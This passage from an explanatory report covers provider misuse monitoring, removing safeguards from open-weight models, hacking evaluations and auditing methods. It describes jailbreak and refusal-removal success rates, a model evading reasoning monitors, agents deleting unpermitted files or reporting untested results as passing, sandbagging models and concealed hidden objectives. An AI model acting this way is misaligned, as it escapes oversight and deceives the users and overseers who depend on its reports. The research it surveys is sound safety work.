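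Ban figures are difficult to compare because the number of accounts can differ from the number of people abusing them. One man in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, while the stolen keys in the ShinyHunters case belonged to innocent customers. A rise in bans could reflect more abuse, better detection, or the same few people signing up repeatedly.

None of these numbers gives a detection rate, which would be

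detection rate = cases caught / (cases caught + cases missed)

Providers' reports include some of the operations they caught but no information about how many they missed. Suppose a provider catches 30 serious operations in a year. Its detection rate would be 91% if it missed 3 others and 9% if it missed 300, but it could publish the same report in either case.

A provider could estimate how often it catches known kinds of abuse by having testers run realistic operations on the live service without warning the investigators, then counting how many the investigators find. The contests described earlier tested classifiers in a similar way, but they measured only whether a forbidden answer got out, not whether staff would notice a month-long campaign on stolen keys. Tips from outsiders offer another rough check, since each concerns an operation that somebody else noticed first. But two out of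 nine is too small a sample to estimate a rate, and the nine were not a random sample.

The companies have an interest in which cases they publish. Anthropic's distillation cases accuse its competitors, and OpenAI's June report concerns campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself. These interests are no reason to think the cases are false. Anthropic banned an account that it linked to the surveillance vendor S2T, and that case matches what journalists had found in leaked documents three years earlier. But a provider has little reason to publish a case that would embarrass it, and outsiders can't see what it left out.

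The published cases show that monitoring finds some serious misuse and that a provider can then cut the user off. Late catches count both for and against monitoring. The attacker who used a stolen key for three weeks might have continued for months on an unmonitored service. But the case also shows that a competent thief can work for some time under Anthropic's monitoring, and the retail chain was broken into before the attacker was caught.

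The record also covers only people who chose a monitored service for at least part of their work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI's page on its February report, notes that operators may use different models at different stages. It says China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves, where no closed provider would see the activity.

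### When a provider tells the police

Cutting off a user protects the provider's service, but may not protect the person the user intends to hurt unless someone also tells the police or the intended victim. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but doesn't explain what makes sharing appropriate. In the cases it describes, it gave governments information on an Iranian user who was tracking American warships, but withheld the names of the biologists because it could not assert that they meant harm.

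The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's automated review had flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after its 18-year-old user killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI said the conversations had not met its standard at the time for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

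OpenAI's monitoring caught the attacker's conversations about eight months before the attack. People at the company read them, and some took them seriously. If there was a failure, it was in the threshold for reporting and in what the ban could accomplish. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria so that staff could report a user who had not named a target, a method or a time. It said specialists in mental health and behaviour would help assess difficult cases, and it promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI also said it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 if the new rules had been in place then.

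No one can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. A lower threshold will produce more false alarms, because very few people who write about violence are planning any. Providers will report more novelists, frightened teenagers and people in distress, and a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them, including some it might have steered towards help. A provider could reduce these harms by sending uncertain cases to trained reviewers first and publishing how many reports it makes and how many turn out to be justified. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's new, lower threshold is better than the old one.

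### Monitoring the model itself

All the cases so far involve a person who misused a model. Providers also monitor for models doing things that neither the user nor the provider wanted. An AI agent asked to repair a program might delete files it had no permission to touch, or report that a test passed without running it. The user may be the victim in these cases, and banning the account would not solve the problem. The provider has to stop the agent, restrict what it can access or retrain the model.

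Monitors also use different evidence for criminals and misbehaving agents. Investigators look at accounts, payments and patterns of requests to catch a criminal, but they compare an agent's actions with its instructions, and may read the reasoning it writes before it acts. In a few of the dating-app conversations, Claude noted in its reasoning that a user was seriously ill or distressed and that the deception could harm them, but its replies stayed in character and did not reveal this.

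But the model writes the text that such a monitor reads. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A provider's success against hackers and propagandists is therefore weak evidence that it would notice misconduct by its own model. The provider would need to test this separately by checking whether the monitor finds known misconduct.

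## What controls remain once the weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot apply safeguards that depend on its own servers to private copies. It cannot run classifiers on those copies, ban the accounts of people who misuse them, or withdraw the model. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights. In most models, this is a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which further training can remove.

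The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for another two weeks. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave the model several layers of protection, including screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. All of these can operate on Z.ai's own service, but someone who runs a private copy gets only the trained refusals. A developer can also publish a classifier, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but it protects only the services whose operators choose to run it.

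### How easily refusals come off

Training a model to refuse changes how it responds to dangerous questions but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can therefore remove the refusals and leave the model about as capable as before.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests at Anthropic that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method. The attacks tried on Claude with its safeguards in place failed. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a false cover story worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of attempts, a trick that requires control over how the model runs worked in 92%, and altering the weights worked every time. Anthropic's API customers could try only the cover story, because they cannot control how Claude runs in that way or alter its weights.

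Altering the weights cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove them themselves. Once one person has posted a modified copy, anyone able to run the original can download that copy instead. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to assume that refusals will stop only people who don't look for a modified copy.

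Some tasks don't require users to alter the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, using prompts alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to attack it. The exploit tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and security professionals do similar work.

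GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI ran the American models with their providers' classifiers on and GLM-5.2 without any, as a private copy would run. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since it did not try to remove the model's refusals.

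### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Missing safeguards matter less when a model has few dangerous skills, so government institutes have begun to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Most of the published work concerns hacking. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute released its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matches GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models of similar skill and counts the months between their releases.

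The institute first tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, breaking into websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, while eight need an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

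The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. It used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

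UK AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. UK AISI gives less weight to results from the simulated network, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The simulated network also had no defenders, unlike real networks.

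Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who easily got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of short tasks. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The figures for the open models use their developers' advertised prices, although UK AISI ran the models elsewhere. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only with tasks that DeepSeek can sometimes complete.

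Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which was about to become an open-weight model. The table combines results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and gives credit for partial progress.

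| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading models at the hardest tasks. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI infer that it can attack a small, poorly defended company on its own once someone has given it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The institutes had switched off the American models' classifiers, so the table compares what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them.

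GLM-5.3 came out within weeks and closed much of the gap. According to Vonk, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and given it only to selected defenders. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. One Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

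CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, which Vonk also summarises, found a wider gap. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking, but about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model 100%. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the highest American score rather than specifically with Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible because the best model in September was stronger than the best one in April, which GLM-5.3 nearly matched.

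In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result from an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

### How long monitoring can hold a skill back

A closed provider can keep a skill from attackers only until someone publishes a model that has it. After that, attackers can run the published model, which the provider can't monitor. For example, Fasano and colleagues recount that the defenders Anthropic let use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone with the hardware could run a model that built exploits nearly as often.

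UK AISI treats the gap as "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. The time helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. jyn's *a year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed. An office that updates its software once a year might gain nothing from a five-month head start.

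Closed models' head start also differs between skills. In July, neither open model in the joint test could take full control of a browser, so a classifier that refused such requests on a closed model withheld help that attackers could not get from either of them. A classifier that refuses help with simpler hacking mostly sends attackers to another model, while its false alarms continue to annoy defenders. A provider could reasonably relax such a classifier once open-weight models have caught up.

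Monitoring may also slow the copying of skills. The Decoder suggests this is why Kimi K3 did so much worse at exploits than at general tasks. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain few examples of that work. This is a guess, because outsiders cannot see what Moonshot trained on. If it is right, the effect was short-lived across the industry. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, which another company's monitoring could not prevent.

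Closed providers still have reason to monitor for misuse of skills that open models also have. The Russian espionage group and the ShinyHunters affiliates were using Claude in 2026, when capable open-weight models were already available. Because they used Claude, Anthropic could cut them off and help their victims. Some attackers will always choose the most convenient or capable service, and monitoring can catch them even when the same skill is available from an open model.

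Nobody knows whether the gap will keep shrinking. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) interprets UK AISI's result as a sign that the gap is narrowing between models that someone can control and models that have spread freely. UK AISI is less sure, and warned in July that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Soon afterwards, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, but CAISI still found the best American models well ahead.

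### What a release adds to what people already have

A dangerous skill in a published model does not by itself show that publication does much harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Roughly,

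marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A published model may give attackers almost no additional help if it only repeats what is in a textbook. It may also add little if they can already get the same help from a closed model, for example with stolen keys, but this applies only when the closed model's safeguards let that help through. Fasano and colleagues found that their attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, so for advanced exploits the baseline should be what attackers can get from Claude with its safeguards on, which is much less than Claude is capable of.

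The answer also depends on who the attacker is. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, points out that Mythos would help an amateur far more than GLM-5.2 would, but that the difference matters less to a state that employs hundreds of hackers. A release may make a criminal with little training much more dangerous while hardly changing what an intelligence service can do.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, thinks critics overstate the danger. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he objected in *Interconnects* that the backlash against open models lumped together too many unknowns. 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises two of his complaints: critics treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and they assume a download is enough, when an attacker also needs computing power and the software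 that lets a model act. The second complaint partly holds for GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware. But attackers can rent that hardware, and smaller models are catching up. In another Anthropic session that Vonk describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays the observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert, who returned to the subject after Anthropic's September report, takes this as a reason not to ban open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because a wave of damaging attacks would have been visible whatever tools the attackers used. But it is little evidence about smaller or quieter misuse. The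 cases in the previous section came to light largely because a provider had records of its customers' activity, and nobody has such records for private copies. A victim who finds malicious code usually cannot tell which model wrote it.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also raises the possibility that the alarm exceeds the threat, noting that Kimi K3 did not take full control in any of the 41 tasks. But Kimi K3 is a different model, and GLM-5.3 did build complete exploits in Anthropic's tests. The same article reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that threats would grow much faster if open models reached the highest level of hacking skill.

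Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk notes that Anthropic's warning suits its business well. The developer jyn sees the same financial motive but thinks the company is right. The main reason to take the warning seriously is that CAISI and Irregular, which do not sell rival models, also found GLM-5.3 better at hacking than any other open-weight model they had tested.

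Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can hide how much risk accumulates. If each new model raised expected harm by 8% over the last one, every developer could truthfully say that its own release adds little, yet expected harm would more than double after ten releases. Developers could see the total increase by comparing each release with the risk at a fixed date as well as with the previous model. They would also need to count the further releases that theirs makes more likely, which is much harder to estimate.

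In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that because these skills are spreading, the security field should stop concentrating on keeping attackers away from the best models. This seems sound for hacking, because defenders can fix the flaws that attackers use. It applies less well to biological weapons, where better defences such as vaccines take much longer to produce than a software update. For those skills, developers have more reason to look for safeguards that still work after the weights are published.

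### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered the training data first with a list of suspicious terms, then with a classifier that examined the documents the list had flagged. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and compared their knowledge of topics related to biological weapons.

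The filtered models knew much less about those topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of related text, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The models were substantially resistant to this, while safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model for an attacker to uncover, but an attacker working on a filtered model has to find the knowledge elsewhere and add it.

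Filtering gave weaker protection when someone supplied the dangerous information at run time. It removes the model's own knowledge but not its ability to read and reason, so a filtered model could still use a dangerous document that a user pasted into the request or a search tool retrieved. Filtering may still hinder a novice who doesn't know what to look for, though less so if the model can search the web for them.

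The models in the study were also tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few harmful documents that the filter misses may affect them more.

Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering reduced the improvement by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

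The difference in subject probably explains much of this. Many questions about biological weapons depend on particular facts, and a model that was not trained on a fact may be unable to work it out. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, and a model that understands how software works can often find ways to break it. Moonshot could not filter out programming knowledge without ruining the model for its customers. The two results were also measured differently, since O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge, while the 81% is for the model as Moonshot released it. Further training on attacks might recover some of the lost points.

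### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers have tried to train safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of the model during training, as an attacker would, then adjusted the original to make the simulated attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning.

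These defences have proved fragile. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that some published defences failed after very small changes to the attack, such as putting the training examples in a different random order. A defence that withstands every attack its inventors tried can still fail against a new one. This matters more for open weights than for a closed service, because attackers can experiment unnoticed on their own copy for as long as they like, and the developer cannot strengthen the defence afterwards.

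Modular training is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia with some of its weights reserved for biology. Text about biology changed only the reserved weights. The team then removed those weights and tested what knowledge remained.

The method was more robust to mislabelled text than ordinary filtering. Once part of the network specialises in biology, the network tends to use that part for unlabelled biology text too. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training. A developer could in principle keep the full model on its own servers for vetted customers and publish the reduced one. But Shilov and colleagues worked with small models and encyclopedia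 articles, and deleting a whole subject is easier than separating dangerous biology from the biology a doctor needs. Like a filtered model, the reduced one could also use information that a user gives it.

### Testing the worst case before release

Attackers can retrain a published model, so testing only the finished product may underestimate the danger. Before release, a developer can instead train the model to be as dangerous as possible and then test it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on security puzzles in a programming environment.

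Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the field much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models is a marginal risk argument that accounts for the improvements an attacker could make.

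OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its estimate is demanding for 2025. But an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better training methods and tools, so a developer should leave a wide margin between the test result and the level it considers unacceptable. A developer that wants to publish also has a reason not to test as hard as it can. Outside testers could reduce that problem if they got the weights before release.

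The government tests described above did not go this far. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals, but the weights were already public, so the result could only inform decisions about later models.

### What hosts can still monitor

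A host can apply nearly all the monitoring that a closed provider uses, including probes, since it has the weights. It can also decline to offer modified versions whose makers have removed the refusals, but it cannot stop anyone from running them elsewhere.

Companies that host the largest models may be an important control. GLM-5.3 is too big to run on a laptop, so many people will use it through a host that could monitor them. A long attack is also harder to disguise than a single question. The simulated attacks in UK AISI's tests used up to 100 million tokens, so a host that reviewed whole sessions would have many chances to notice something wrong.

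Little is known about how well hosts use these chances. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and warns that results, especially for safeguards, could differ on Z.ai's API or other hosts. Its finding that the model refused none of the ten exploit tasks therefore describes a private copy. A host with a good classifier might have blocked all ten. Testers could find out by sending the same requests to many hosts, as they do with closed models.

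Competition makes strict monitoring harder to sustain. Every host of GLM-5.3 sells much the same product, so one that pays for classifiers and wrongly refuses some security researchers may lose customers to a cheaper host that checks nothing. A host also won't know that another host has banned a customer unless the two companies share information. Forwarding services such as OpenRouter may send parts of the same attack to different hosts, in which case the forwarding service is better placed than any single host to see the pattern.

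A cloud company that only rents out machines knows who pays and how much computing they use, but normally not what the requests and answers contain. It can act on a complaint from a victim or the police, but it does not continuously monitor what the model is doing. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that businesses that run GLM-5.2 themselves have to supply their own access controls, logs and monitoring. A bank may do this well, since it wants to know what its employees and AI agents are doing, but a criminal who runs a private copy can leave the monitoring out.

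## What can outsiders find out from public weights that an API does not show?

A researcher can use a private copy of a model as freely as a criminal can. Researchers can read and change the model's internal activity, retrain the model, and repeat a test later on exactly the same weights. An ordinary API allows little of this. Tests that used this access have exposed things that direct questions missed, though clever questioning has often done as well or better. In some of the best-known audits, the weights were useful mainly because they provided a copy without the company's filters.

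### What each kind of access permits

Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as adding the weights, the architecture and all the activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also requires the training data and the process that produced the model. Most open-weight releases don't meet this stricter definition because their developers keep the data private.

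| What a tester wants to do | Through an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Yes, subject to the provider's filters | Yes, without filters |
| See the probabilities of words the model did not choose | If the provider shows them | Yes |
| Write the first words of the model's answer | If the provider allows it | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | If the provider offers it, on examples it can screen | Yes |
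| Read or change internal activity | No | Yes |
| Repeat a test on the same model years later | Only if the provider keeps it available and unchanged | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | Only if the developer published it |

Changing the internal activity helps a tester find causes. A probe may show that a model's activations look different when it lies, but that difference could be a side effect. To check, the tester can add a pattern to the activations while the model is running:

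h′ = h + a · v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the pattern and a is its strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones. Researchers call adding v to the activations steering. If it changes the model's answers and adding an irrelevant pattern does not, v probably plays a part in the behaviour.

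Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that a model conceals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. One team trained several models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team had to identify the underperforming ones. Questioning failed because the first team had trained those models to imitate a weaker model. Probes did better but also raised false alarms over harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the first team had added as distractions.

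Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every underperforming model. It also improved some models that were not underperforming, so the second team still got most of its verdicts wrong. These errors matter less to a tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the test measures the model's full ability either way. An API with fine-tuning might be enough for this method if the provider let outsiders fine-tune on dangerous subjects.

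### A secret word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built a simple example from the party game Taboo. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about its own secret word without ever saying it, even when the user guessed correctly. Each model's word appeared nowhere in its training data, so the model had to infer it from the example hints.

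Asking for the word never worked. One model's secret was "smile", and although it never wrote the word, the team could read it in the model's activations. A model normally converts its activations into word probabilities only after the last layer. The "logit lens" applies that final step early:

p = softmax(W · h)

In this formula, h is the list of activations at an earlier layer, W is the grid of weights the model uses to score every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The team averaged these probabilities over each answer, left out the words the model had written, and listed the five most likely tokens that remained. In ten attempts, the secret word appeared on the list at least once for 75% of the models. When the team allowed only one guess per attempt, it appeared at least once for 35%.

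Hostile prompts written by another AI model extracted the secret word from only 17.5% of the models, but two other black-box methods did much better. After a few rounds of the game, the team began the model's answer with a phrase such as "My secret word is", and 70% of the models completed it correctly. They also gave the hints to a second model, which guessed the word for 95% of the models. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing would work as well on a model that conceals an objective, since such a model would not give hints.

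*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a later study with some of the same researchers, also found that internal evidence helped, but less than other methods did. A model asked directly about its secret could refuse without using the secret, which left little evidence of it in the activations. Auditors may therefore need good questions even when they have the weights.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

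*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports the most direct comparison of access levels. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, so a poor answer that exploits one can still score well. The researchers trained a model to seek out such mistakes, then trained it to conceal that objective.

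Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the experiment as a case where access decided the outcome.

But the experiment cannot show how much the weights contributed, because the three successful teams also had the data. A team that searched the data well might have found the objective without looking at the model's activations. To separate the effects of the weights and the data, the researchers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with the data and an API. The API group also had only one team, which may have been unlucky or less skilled.

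In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could play repeatedly because they remembered nothing from earlier attempts. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools, which put the model's internal activity into readable form, and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Single agents found the objective in 13% of runs, and groups that pooled their findings did so in 42%. Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. The company had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

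If people need both kinds of evidence too, downloading an open-weight model gives them only part of what the three successful teams had.

### Comparing tools on many models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was writing programs that passed the expected tests without solving the problem. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents that described the model. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method.

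An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Uses internal activity | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
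| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

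Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the rate fell by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did worst because it made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

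Results varied widely from case to case. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain English, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

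AuditBench does not show that API access is enough, because all three of the best tools bypass the normal chat format, and a provider can forbid that. Anyone with a private copy of the weights can use them freely. With ordinary chat, which every API allows, the investigator found the planted behaviour only about a third of the time. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training, and the investigator, Haiku 4.5, was far from the strongest available by the end of 2026.

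Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's level of access separately from the number of queries and the computing power used for analysis. Internal access added little when the task was to estimate how differently a small model treated two groups of people, because the auditor could work this out from the outputs and mainly needed more of them. Internal access was decisive when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at spotting these substitutions.

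The team trained lie detectors on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They measured the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. Detectors trained on 3,000 examples without the model's internal activations averaged 0.90. With activations from one layer near the output, the average was 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers improved the results almost not at all, so a closed provider could support this kind of audit without handing over the whole model.

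The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one new kind, more internal access made the results worse, perhaps because the detector had learned details specific to the lies in its training set.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Public weights have also allowed outsiders to audit real products. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. The security company added details that should not affect the code, such as who had ordered it and where they were. It tried 121 variations, including one with no added details, and ran each task five times per variation. A language model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, the model was right 91%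 of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the request had no added details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests, only as a possible explanation, that training R1 to comply with China's rules on political content taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes.

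Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking results. The company gave the rate for the Tibetan control system but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers. The sample sizes add to this concern. Each variation produced 250 answers, so the 27.2% rate represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 without the added details. If the answers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. Across 120 variations, one or two chance increases of that size would be unsurprising. CrowdStrike says several triggers had statistically significant effects but does not publish the rates needed to check this.

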